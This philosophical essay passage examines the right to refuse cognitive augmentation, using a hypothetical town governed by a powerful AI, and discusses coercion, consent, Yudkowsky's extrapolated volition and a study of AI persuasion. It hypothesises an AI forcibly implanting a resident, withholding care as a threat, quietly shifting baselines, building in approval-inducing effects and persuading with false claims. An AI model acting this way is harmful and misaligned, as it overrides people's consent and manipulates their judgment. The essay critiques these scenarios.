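In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It sets standards for governments but does not bind them as a treaty would, so a worker whose employer demanded an implant would still have to rely on national law.

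The law also treats the two sides of cognitive liberty unevenly. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, which many European countries have ratified, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, so it restricts people who want genetic enhancement. This protects refusers indirectly, by slowing down everyone else, but gives them no claim to a manageable life if others enhance themselves anyway.

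### Threats, offers and the baseline

Pressure well short of force can still leave a person with little real choice. To decide when pressure amounts to coercion, philosophers usually start by distinguishing threats from offers. Robert Nozick, in a 1969 essay, and Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, both compared a person's situation if she refuses a proposal with a baseline. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves her below the baseline, and an offer if refusing leaves her at the baseline and accepting leaves her above it.

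Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events, and pointed out that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Wertheimer preferred the moral baseline, so that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than she is entitled to be. He added that a threat coerces only if the person has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

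This baseline test cannot show what people are entitled to, so anyone who applies it needs an account of rights first. It also applies only to proposals, and much of the pressure to augment might come from people who haven't proposed anything.

If the AI sedates Edda and implants a device, it violates her right to refuse by force. It has made no proposal, so we don't need a baseline to see the violation. If it says it will stop treating her arthritis unless she accepts the device, it threatens her, because she is entitled to the treatment. She also has no reasonable alternative, since Wexcombe has only one hospital.

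**Conditional benefits.** Suppose the AI lends to bakers like Ruth at 8%, then offers 5% to anyone who gets an implant, because borrowers with implants default less often. If Ruth refuses, she still pays 8%, so this is an offer. Now suppose the AI instead raises the standard rate to 12% and a month later announces a "discount" to 8% for people with implants. If Ruth refuses, she pays 12% and is worse off than before the increase, though the AI can describe the change as a benefit.

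Many competing lenders create a rough market rate for comparison. In Wexcombe, the AI sets both rates, so it can turn a threat into an offer by changing the baseline first. The residents would need to set the standard terms, and have some way to check them, before the AI offered any reward for getting an implant.

Employment raises the same problem. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) consider an employer who makes staff wear brain-reading headsets to improve their concentration. They think forcing people to have implants could infringe their right to bodily integrity, whereas a compulsory headset may be no worse in itself than compulsory training. They leave open whether workers have a right to let their minds wander occasionally. If they do, the headset could violate their cognitive liberty. By the baseline test, the employer threatens a worker if she is entitled to keep her job without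 the headset, but she and the employer would dispute whether she is.

If a baker in the next town gets an implant and then makes better bread for less money, Ruth may lose customers to him. But he has not proposed anything to her, and she isn't entitled to her customers. By Nozick's and Wertheimer's test he has not coerced her, even if she can save her shop only by getting an implant herself.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, suggests that competitive pressure of this kind might count as "a soft form of coercion", since people may have to enhance themselves just to stay as well off as they were. This uses a person's previous position as the baseline, but an example from Douglas shows why that baseline is too generous. Jane can't afford the latest textbook, which all her classmates have, so she takes a drug that helps her study. Her classmates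 lose ground to her, but their earlier advantage was unfair, and it is doubtful that she has any reason to spare them the loss.

The rival could also be the AI itself. Erler and Müller describe Elon Musk's argument that humans will become obsolete unless they merge with AI, and they expect the case for merging to grow stronger as AI systems outperform people at more kinds of work. A stronger agent then puts pressure on people to augment themselves just by doing their jobs better than they can.

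People build the world around their own abilities. The philosopher Daniel Wikler observes that the height of stairs and the size of grocery bags depend on how tall and strong people are, as Lim (2016) notes in *The Habits of Highly Successful Cyborgs*. If most people became much stronger, shops might start selling bigger bags, which would be too heavy for customers who hadn't changed. Nobody would have threatened those customers, and they would be no weaker than before.

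### An illustration with a threshold

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an unaugmented person has an ability of 100 and an augmented one has 150. Ordinary life, including filling in forms and following a doctor's explanation, demands 90% of the average ability. If a share p of the population has augmented, then

average = 100 + 50p

demand = 0.9 × (100 + 50p) = 90 + 45p

A refuser falls below the demand when 90 + 45p is greater than 100, which happens once p exceeds 10/45, or about 22%.

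| Share augmented | Average ability | Demand | Refuser's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 10% | 105 | 94.5 | +5.5 |
| 22.2% | 111.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 125 | 112.5 | −12.5 |
| Nearly 100% | 150 | 135 | −35 |

The refuser's ability is 100 in every row, and the augmented don't gain much relative to what life requires either. When everybody had 100 and life required 90, people had about 11% more ability than they needed. Now that nearly everybody has 150 and life requires 135, the augmented still have about 11% more than they need. Economists call a good "positional" if its value depends on having more of it than other people. Lim gives the example of height, since nobody sees over the crowd any better if everyone grows taller. Intelligence is only partly positional, because a cleverer person can also solve more of her own problems, however clever other people are.

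It is hard to say who, if anyone, has coerced the refusers. In a town of 6,000, the 1,334th person to augment pushes the demand above 100, but she raises it by only 0.0075 points, exactly as much as each person before her, and she has only used her own cognitive liberty. Neither she nor the 1,334 together have made anyone a proposal, so by Nozick's and Wertheimer's test they have not coerced anybody.

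That leaves whoever decided that ordinary life should demand 90% of the average. If the figure results from thousands of separate decisions by shops, schools and offices, there may be no such person. In Wexcombe, however, the AI designs the forms, the lessons and the market. If it lets them become too hard for unaugmented residents, it has made implants a condition of getting medical care and credit on ordinary terms. Residents are entitled to at least the medical care, so the unaugmented face the same choice as if the AI had threatened them, and it seems reasonable to judge the AI as though it had.

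The threshold also allows a patient agent to bypass the right to refuse. Some people who fall below the demand will give in and get implants, which raises the demand for the rest and leads more of them to do the same. An AI that wanted everyone in a town to be augmented might therefore need to persuade only the keenest 22%, with honest offers. Most of the others would follow, signing consent forms without anyone having threatened them. A right that rules out only force and threats would not prevent this.

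The threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If augmented ability is 200 instead of 150, refusers fall behind once about 11% have augmented. If augmented ability stays at 150 but ordinary life requires 80% of the average instead of 90%, they fall behind at 50%. If it requires two-thirds of the average or less, they never fall behind, because two-thirds of 150 is 100.

### Harms to people who stay as they are

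Refusers can suffer harm without anyone coercing them. Douglas identifies five ways in which one person's enhancement might harm others. It could put rivals at a disadvantage and pressure them to enhance themselves too. It could also make people better at deliberate harm. The US Air Force, for example, has approved the drug modafinil to help sleep-deprived pilots fight. Enhancement could weaken the feelings that stop people from hurting each other, perhaps because the enhanced become too different from everyone else to sympathise with them. Finally, widespread voluntary use might tempt a government to make enhancement compulsory. Douglas points out that primary education became compulsory partly because people believed it would make workers more productive.

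The remaining harm is the most worrying one for a town like Wexcombe. Most people think ordinary adults are entitled to set up political institutions too complicated for children and some adults with cognitive disabilities. If so, beings with far greater abilities might be entitled to set up institutions too complicated for ordinary adults. Their existence would then make it permissible to exclude people whom it would have been wrong to exclude before. Under the baseline test, people who refused augmentation would be entitled to less, and treatment that used to count as a threat might no longer count as one.

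Dall'Agnol would reply that every person has the same basic rights, including the right to vote and take part in government, whatever her abilities. This helps answer Douglas's point, but equal moral status is not enough, because children have it too and adults still govern without them. Dall'Agnol also needs a fixed standard of competence that ordinary adults meet, however clever others become. Lim takes such a standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of the good is owed equal justice, and that a greater capacity does not entitle anyone to more.

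Inglese and Lavazza also identify a harm to privacy. Someone who wears a device that detects other people's emotions or thoughts, perhaps to improve his social skills, violates the mental privacy of everyone he meets, including any who have refused every device themselves.

Douglas doesn't conclude that governments should ban enhancement. Enhanced people might produce more, lower prices and speed up research, which would also benefit people who decline enhancement. A ban also has risks, such as unsafe underground use or failing to solve problems like climate change in time. A rule against every policy with a serious risk would therefore forbid both allowing enhancement and banning it.

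Justice can also favor enhancement. Douglas imagines that a racist government has denied a minority proper schooling. A later government helps correct the injustice by giving the minority intensive courses and, because the courses aren't enough alone, a drug that improves learning. He concludes only that nobody can know whether the harms of enhancement are decisive without weighing them against the benefits. So the right to refuse augmentation probably can't include a right to have everyone else refuse too. The residents of Wexcombe, for example, may end up taking medicines that augmented chemists discovered.

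### A guaranteed minimum

If other people may augment, one way to protect those at the bottom is to tie what they get to what those at the top have. Lim, writing in a student journal, proposes that the least advantaged should have access to enough enhancement to meet eight conditions. They should be able to

- get protection against harm and coercion, especially by the most enhanced
- contribute something to society, so that even the most enhanced gain from cooperating with them
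- avoid manipulation and deception by the most enhanced
- have the self-confidence to make their own decisions
- choose from a decent variety of occupations
- have the respect of everyone else
- take part in public decisions, such as voting and jury service, on an equal footing
- mix with the most enhanced and move between social classes.

The level that meets these conditions rises as the most enhanced people pull ahead. Lim takes this idea from the philosopher Debra Satz, who argues that the schooling a citizen needs depends partly on how much the best-educated have. Suppose the cleverest 10% of people can easily deceive the least clever 10%. A government could raise the bottom group's abilities, limit the top group's, or punish deception and pay for investigators able to detect it.

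In Lim's view, adults may decline the enhancement, as they may decline cancer treatment under a public health service, and may accept it later. But the guarantee does little for an adult who keeps refusing. In the illustration, a free implant would raise anyone who took it from 100 to 150, while someone who refused it would stay at 100 and face a higher demand. She would benefit only from the parts of the guarantee that don't depend on her own abilities, such as laws against deception.

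The minimum also poses a problem when the most capable agent is a machine. An implant might let Ruth see through an augmented banker, but none that anyone can now describe would let her do the same with an AI that predicts her reactions better than she does. Only institutions with power over the AI could then meet the condition on manipulation.

Children are a harder case. If being unenhanced would leave a child below the minimum for life, Lim thinks society should make the enhancement compulsory, as most countries do with schooling. His argument is strongest for changes people can't make later. An eye implant that takes pictures can wait until the child grows up, but genetic changes have to come before birth, and cochlear implants work best in young children.

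This compulsion would depend on what other people chose. If the minimum were the demand in the illustration, Tomas's parents could refuse for him while 20% of people were augmented, but not once 25% were. As each generation grew up, fewer adults would remain unaugmented, although no adult had lost the right to refuse. Lim accepts that society could instead stop people from enhancing so far that others fall below the minimum. He leans against this because of the benefits it would give up, and says the answer depends on how large those benefits turn out to be.

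### The case for compulsory moral enhancement

Lim would override refusal for the child's own sake, while the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued for overriding it for everyone's sake. They say modern technology lets a few people do enormous damage, for example with weapons of mass destruction, and lets large numbers of people damage the climate together. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. Moral education has been too slow to correct this. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that if scientists find a safe and effective way to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, it should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

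John Harris, another philosopher who generally supports enhancement, replied that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that freedom. Persson and Savulescu answered that people who are kind by temperament are no less free than anyone else, so a treatment that made others more like them need not reduce freedom. This answers Harris fairly well, provided the treatment only shifts temperaments and doesn't block choices.

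It works less well against Ratoff's account, because Ratoff objects to the method. A treatment that makes someone kinder without giving him a reason to be kind bypasses his judgement, just as the magnetic device bypassed the judgement of the opponent of vaccines. Persson and Savulescu could say that preventing a catastrophe outweighs one violation of mental autonomy, but their proposal would involve billions of violations.

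Inglese and Lavazza object to compulsory enhancement because it would let a few decision-makers choose how much of everyone's mental integrity to give up for a greater good, when basic rights are supposed to be safe even from democratic majorities. But they would also limit the other side of cognitive liberty, the freedom to accept enhancement. They want to stop people from freely giving up their mental integrity outside medicine, because a person whose mind has changed radically may be unable to go back, or even to compare her new state with the old one.

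The science is also far from what the argument needs. Douglas mentions drugs that lower testosterone, which may reduce reoffending among some sex offenders, though the evidence was inconclusive when he wrote. He also mentions drugs that have shown promise against impulsive violence in certain groups. Making some people less likely to commit one kind of crime is very different from giving a whole population a better sense of justice.

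A large gap in capability also changes the argument for compulsory moral enhancement. Because one person with a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster, the argument allows almost no exceptions, and a town like Wexcombe could not opt out. But it assumes that nobody can stop that person by less drastic means. An AI that can predict most of what people will do next week could probably guard the dangerous materials or interrupt the plot. This surveillance would also restrict freedom, but it would not require altering six thousand people's brains.

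The AI would also have to decide what counts as a moral improvement. It might mistake obedience for a virtue, and residents it had made more trusting would have trouble noticing the error.

### Keeping refusal liveable

For refusal to remain a choice that ordinary people can live with, a stronger agent has to do more than avoid force and threats. It should first set a baseline. The AI in Wexcombe could publish a list of what every resident gets with or without implants, including medical care, schooling, a vote and credit on standard terms. It should publish the list before offering anyone a reward for augmenting, and the residents should control any later changes to it.

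The AI also has to limit what essential services demand of people. In the illustration, it could keep the demand at 90 permanently, or at no more than two-thirds of the average. Wexcombe could measure the average among its own residents, none of whom has an implant. But that wouldn't help Ruth deal with a supplier in the next town whose contracts only augmented people can follow. She would need a simpler contract with the same legal force.

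Services built for people with an ability of 100 may be slower or less precise than services built for people with 150. A human government might say that it couldn't afford to run both, but an AI that already predicts how each resident will read a form can probably write two versions of it with little extra effort. A more able agent therefore has less excuse for accidentally harming people who refuse augmentation, although it can also do so more easily.

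The AI could close the gap more easily by filling in every form for the residents. They would keep access to the hospital and the market, but would become more dependent and might learn less. Where it can, the AI should make the task manageable for an unaugmented person instead of taking it over.

People should also be able to change their minds in either direction. Someone who declines at thirty should be able to accept at fifty on the same terms, and someone who accepts should be able to switch the device off wherever that is medically possible, as the 2020 version of the Chilean bill provided. For Tomas, the AI should find out whether the implant would work nearly as well at eighteen. If it would, waiting means he learns geometry slowly for a few more years, but the decision remains his. If it would not, either choice takes some options away from him, and his right to refuse isn't enough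 to decide the matter, because he is not yet old enough to exercise it fully.

None of this guarantees that people who refuse augmentation will keep up. Ruth may still lose her customers to the augmented baker in the next town. The AI owes her a loan on the standard terms and a contract she can read, but it doesn't have to make sure she keeps her customers.

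## Consent to a change that alters the person consenting

Suppose Ruth loses so many customers to the augmented baker that she decides to have the implant after all. Nobody has threatened her, the terms are fair and the surgeon has explained the risks. Doctors normally treat a patient's consent as valid if she is competent, understands what she is agreeing to and decides freely. But this implant will change how Ruth thinks and perhaps what she cares about. She can't fully understand the life she is choosing, and if she approves of it later, that may be because of the implant.

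### Choosing a life one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul analysed choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, such as the taste of durian. Some also change what people value most, and having a child often does both. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted tell you it's wonderful, and that you won't understand why until you become one too.

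Decision theorists usually advise people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Ruth can look up the chance of an infection, but she can't put a value on augmented life without knowing what it is like. Even if she could, she would have to decide whose values to use. Suppose they were as follows:

| | By Ruth's present values | By augmented Ruth's values |
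|---|---|---|
| Life without the implant | 8 | 3 |
| Life with the implant | 5 | 9 |

Ruth now rates life without the implant at 8 and life with it at 5, but after augmentation she would rate them at 3 and 9. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing such choices take a weighted average of their different selves' values. If Ruth gives her present values a weight of w and her later values 1 − w, the implant scores 9 − 4w and life without it scores 3 + 5w, so she should accept if w is below 2/3. But if she declines, the augmented Ruth will never exist. If only selves who will actually exist count, declining scores 8, and she should accept only if w is below 1/4. Medical facts don't determine w, so an AI that chose it for her would in effect be choosing whether she gets the implant.

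Ruth could ask the many people around Wexcombe who already have implants. Paul objects that someone who decides based on other people's reports sets aside her own point of view in one of the most personal choices she will ever make. This seems too strict, since people sensibly rely on such reports when deciding whether to emigrate or retire. The bigger problem is that the reports come from people whose values have changed. Augmented Ruth would recommend the implant, but present Ruth could still be right that it would give her less of what she cares about now.

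Valid consent can't require knowing what life will be like after the change, because then nobody could consent to becoming a parent. Ruth should know that the implant may change her values in ways nobody has predicted, how often people regret having it, and whether a surgeon can reverse it. That is enough for valid consent, even though it won't tell her whether she is choosing well.

### Approving because of the change

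Sen and Nussbaum's distrust of contentment applies to both sides here. People's preferences can adapt to their circumstances, which the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated with the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The residents of Wexcombe may be happy without implants because they have never had them, and their neighbours may be happy with implants because they can no longer imagine life without them.

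*Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* recounts the philosopher David DeGrazia's argument that changing someone's core traits is not obviously wrong if she autonomously consents. But a change to the brain might produce approval directly. Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, imagines Kelly, an art director who uses neuroscience to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful. The procedure works, but it also changes her personality in ways she didn't foresee, and she likes the result. Her husband thinks she likes it only because the procedure changed her. The philosopher Karsten Witt had argued that a similar patient's approval wasn't really his own, because brain stimulation had produced it without any deliberation.

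Varelius replies with a story about Larry himself. A few years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, started jogging and slept eight hours a night. He became more creative and cheerful, his personality changed in unexpected ways, and he approved of the change. Diet and sleep bypassed his reasoning too, yet most people would call his approval autonomous. Larry's change was slower and took more work, but Varelius argues that this doesn't make it less direct. Kelly didn't know that her personality might change, so her original decision may not have been autonomous, but Varelius concludes that her approval still can be.

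*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* is stricter about treatments that aim to change moral emotions. It argues that they bypass reasoning and make even a consenting person a passive recipient, whereas therapy and education require effort. Effort would distinguish Larry from Kelly, but it is unclear why jogging should make a new personality more one's own.

Varelius also assumes that nobody else controls the change, which might not be true in Wexcombe, where the AI could design the implant. Suppose the AI added a small effect that made people fond of their implants. Ruth would then approve however badly the rest of the change turned out, so her approval would be no evidence that it had gone well. Kelly's approval is better evidence if the procedure could have left her regretting it. Anyone who cites augmented people's satisfaction as evidence should first check whether they could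 have been dissatisfied.

Approving of a change afterwards, even autonomously, does not amount to having consented to it. If the AI had given Ruth an implant while she slept, it would have violated her right to refuse, even if she was glad about it later.

### Present, later and idealised selves

An agent that wants to know whether an implant would be good for Ruth could ask Ruth as she is, Ruth as she would become, or an idealised Ruth who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly, but any of them could be wrong.

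A person can be wrong to refuse a treatment when the problem it would remove is causing the refusal. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment because he is certain he will never enjoy anything again, and that certainty is a symptom of his depression.

A later self may approve of whatever happened. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses parents who decide not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant because he will grow up to be glad they didn't. He probably will, since by then his friends and his way of life will depend on his being deaf. But he would probably have been glad of the implant too if they had chosen it, so they can't use his later gladness to decide.

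Consulting an idealised self may be less safe than it seems. The philosopher David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a person with full information and a perfect mind might see her ordinary life as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and might even conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Peter Railton had suggested asking what the idealised person would want for herself if she were about to return to her ordinary condition. This helps, but idealised Ruth may understand ordinary life no better than ordinary Ruth understands augmented life.

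It therefore makes sense to give the three different roles. Only present Ruth can give or withhold consent. The experience of augmented people is evidence for her to consider, and the AI can use its model of idealised Ruth to find arguments to put to the real Ruth. The depressed man may be an exception, if his illness leaves him unable to make this particular decision.

### Whether more autonomy could justify an unwanted implant

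So far the worry has been that augmentation makes people less autonomous. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, argue that it can make them more so:

1. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, but nearly all of them give reasoning a part in it.
2. Many of the clearest violations of autonomy, such as brainwashing and deception, work by impairing a person's reasoning.
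3. Cognitive enhancement can improve reasoning, for instance by helping people understand their options and criticise arguments.
4. So cognitive enhancement will generally make people more autonomous.
5. Autonomy is valuable, so there is a reason to pursue cognitive enhancement.

Schaefer and colleagues' evidence for the fourth step includes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone around them did. Later studies found that more intelligent people conformed less. But these studies compared different people, so they don't show that raising one person's intelligence would make her more independent. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on deception.

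Better reasoning can also fail to help. An addict may know he wants to stop and still take the drug. Schaefer and colleagues accept that some people think too much to reach a decision, and that someone with many false beliefs might use a better mind to build more elaborate ones. They reply that the second objection would count equally against education, and that they claim only that enhancement generally increases autonomy. Their argument is a fairly strong reason to offer people enhancement.

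Suppose Edda refuses the implant, as she refused her operation. If autonomy is valuable and the implant would give her more of it, the AI might conclude that it should give it to her anyway. It could add that her refusal is less autonomous than the approval she would give afterwards.

Schaefer and colleagues deny that less autonomous people should have more decisions made for them. They say the solution is generally to help such people become more autonomous. Their view implies that the AI shouldn't run Edda's life, but it doesn't clearly rule out a brain implant, which is one way of making her more autonomous.

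A better reason to leave her alone is that respecting autonomy differs from promoting it. Schaefer and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may violate a person's autonomy to increase it, just as nobody may lie to a person to make her better at spotting lies. They answer it only for genetic changes to embryos. An embryo is not yet an autonomous agent, its parents have to decide without its input whether or not they change it, and one can reasonably presume that the future child would agree. None of this applies to Edda. She is already an autonomous agent, and because she has said no, her consent can't be presumed.

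Schaefer and colleagues add in a footnote that if prenatal enhancement did violate a right, the gain in autonomy might outweigh a very slight violation. Someone who treated autonomy purely as a quantity to maximise could try to extend this to Edda, but they would then have no reason to stop at one implant. However capable Edda became, the AI could propose another upgrade, and her refusal would again be less autonomous than her later approval, so no refusal would ever count. To avoid this, the right to refuse has to depend on basic autonomy, which Edda already has.

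### Acting on what people would want

An AI might try to avoid overriding anyone by working out what people would want if they understood more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligent AI safe, set out the best-known version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

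Yudkowsky then extends this to all of humanity. The AI builds a model of each living person's mind and works out what they would want if four things were different:

| People's wishes if they | What the AI changes in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | It corrects false beliefs | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| Thought faster | It adds time and intelligence | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
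| Were more the people they wished they were | It gives their ideals more weight against their impulses | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, so the AI leaves that wish out |
| Had grown up farther together | It lets the modelled people influence each other | People develop in company, not alone in a padded cell |

The AI then estimates how far it can trust the results. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". If you would refuse a banana when you had one and complain when you didn't, your wishes about bananas are muddled. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now.

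The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs much more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

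Finally, the AI acts only on the wishes that cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly everyone might object to becoming paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, it would keep options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer or shut down.

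People's extrapolated wishes might also be for a different AI, or for none, in which case the system would replace itself or switch off. Yudkowsky therefore intended the system as a starting point for finding out what people want. In the same essay, he had second thoughts about including the rules about coherence in that starting point, because they could make the designers' mistakes too hard to correct.

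This proposal may not respect people's development, because the growing up would happen in a model. Simulated residents of Wexcombe would learn, argue and mature, and the real residents would get the conclusions. Tomas would be in a similar position if the AI gave him the geometry proofs he would have written five years later. They would be correct, and in a sense his own, but he wouldn't have learned to write them. The right to develop protects what people do for themselves, so even a perfect prediction of the result can't replace doing it.

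Yudkowsky replies that people value self-reliance and would presumably still value it if they knew more, so the AI might find that they want to work things out themselves. He mentions that one way to help Fred is to let him pick the wrong box and learn to choose more carefully. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could simply vote. He also thinks the AI should set a few background rules that people can understand, rather than optimise every detail of their lives.

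However, most of this is what Yudkowsky hopes the process would produce. He leaves such rules out of the initial design because they are guesses and would be hard to remove later. He also expects something about the result to horrify people today, and one of his examples is "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not." He also raises the possibility of a rule that every mind must grow to a certain level before deciding what to become. So the design guarantees neither the right to refuse nor the right to develop.

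He accepts this risk because people in the past would have been poor judges of the present. Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of America in 2000, including interracial marriage, and it would have been wrong to give them a veto. This is a good argument for letting moral views change, but a weaker one for altering people against their will, because the changes between 1800 and 2000 didn't require operating on the Americans of 1800.

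Critics also ask why the AI shouldn't follow each person's own extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky answers that this would make the designers' rules about how individuals interact permanent, while a collective process could still switch to an individual one later. He adds that an infant's mind, extrapolated alone, might not want to become a human adult. He is right that fixing anything in advance has a drawback. But if guaranteeing a right to refuse turned out to be unwise, the refusers could still change their minds. Without that right, if the AI altered them, they might all approve afterwards, and nobody would notice the mistake.

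Combining people's wishes is also dangerous. One suggestion is to have representatives of different views bargain, with a randomly chosen person taking over if the talks fail. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up everything they hoped to gain to get a deal. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and said that anyone who can't reliably see this point, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to build such a system.

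The AI in Wexcombe could use extrapolation more modestly, by telling Ruth that she would probably regret the implant, explaining why and letting her decide. Yudkowsky recommends similar restraint between humans, saying they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He thinks different rules apply to a superintelligence, because one that explained the danger of a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer.

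### Raising animals to human-like intelligence

Like infants, animals can't consent. Some writers still think that humans should raise other animals to human-like intelligence, or "uplift" them, a term that David Brin's science fiction novels made popular. In 2008 the futurist George Dvorsky argued that humans would have a duty to do this once it became possible. He drew on Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. On this argument, someone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee would want access to uplift. The bioethicist Sarah Chan argued in 2009 that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too.

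The technology is a long way off. In 2020 researchers in Germany and Japan reported that they had given marmoset fetuses a gene found only in humans, which made the outer layer of their brains larger and more folded. They did not let the animals be born, partly because they couldn't foresee the effects.

Nussbaum's account of animals counts against uplift. She judges an animal's life by what is normal for its species, and regards sign language in chimpanzees as an extra that human scientists added. On her view, a chimpanzee doesn't need language. Defenders of uplift can reply that evolution did not shape these norms to promote anyone's welfare, and that humans who want longer lives don't accept the norm for their own species.

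Defenders of uplift have a harder time answering the objection about consent. An uplifted chimpanzee might thank the people who changed it, but this would be an extreme version of Kelly's approval, because the uplift would have created its ability to approve. Schaefer and colleagues can presume a future child's consent with more confidence, because she will normally grow up able to judge her parents' decision whether or not they enhance her. A chimpanzee could judge the decision only if someone uplifted it. Dvorsky's argument from Rawls has a similar weakness, since the imagined chooser reasons like a human and probably values human abilities already.

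The right to develop doesn't require uplift either, because people who leave a wild chimpanzee alone don't block its development, as they would by keeping it in a bare cage.

A superintelligence could make Dvorsky's argument about humans, who might seem as limited to it as chimpanzees seem to us. Unlike chimpanzees, the residents of Wexcombe can understand what an implant does well enough to refuse it. But if the AI proposed a change and no resident could follow the explanation, they could no more consent to it than a chimpanzee could, even if they signed a form. The AI could instead offer smaller steps, each of which the residents could understand and decline. Even then, a long series of steps might lead to a change they would have refused at the start.

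### Agreeing with a better persuader

An agent that explains a change may also be persuading people to accept it, even when they can follow the explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers, with £1,000 bonuses on offer.

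In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

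| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters, but slowing the AI brought it down to their level. Hackenburg and colleagues think much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

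In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

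An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, did less well in *This House Debates AI*, winning 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters. But raters judged those debates, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

These experiments don't show that an AI can talk anyone into anything. About half of the people who initially opposed the position still didn't support it after talking to the AI, and a chat about policy with a stranger is very different from a decision about brain surgery. But the AI in Wexcombe is far more capable than any system in these experiments, because it can predict which wording will change a particular resident's mind.

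Persuasion doesn't invalidate consent just because the persuader is more skilled. Patients can consent to treatment even though their doctors usually know more, and the right to mental autonomy, as Ratoff describes it, permits unsolicited arguments. The AI's skill is an objection only if people can change their minds for bad reasons. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, Ruth might agree to the implant because the AI made many claims, without being able to tell which were false. An honest AI could also mislead her by choosing the forty true facts that favour the implant from the thousands it knows. If the AI could have talked her out of the implant just as easily, her consent mostly reflects which side it chose to argue.

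Better reasoning might protect her somewhat, as Schaefer and colleagues would expect, but the closest evidence shows only a small difference. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Yudkowsky's idea of distance offers even less protection. He counts an extrapolated wish as close if the person would readily agree to it once someone explained it, but a good enough persuader could get the same agreement to distant wishes.

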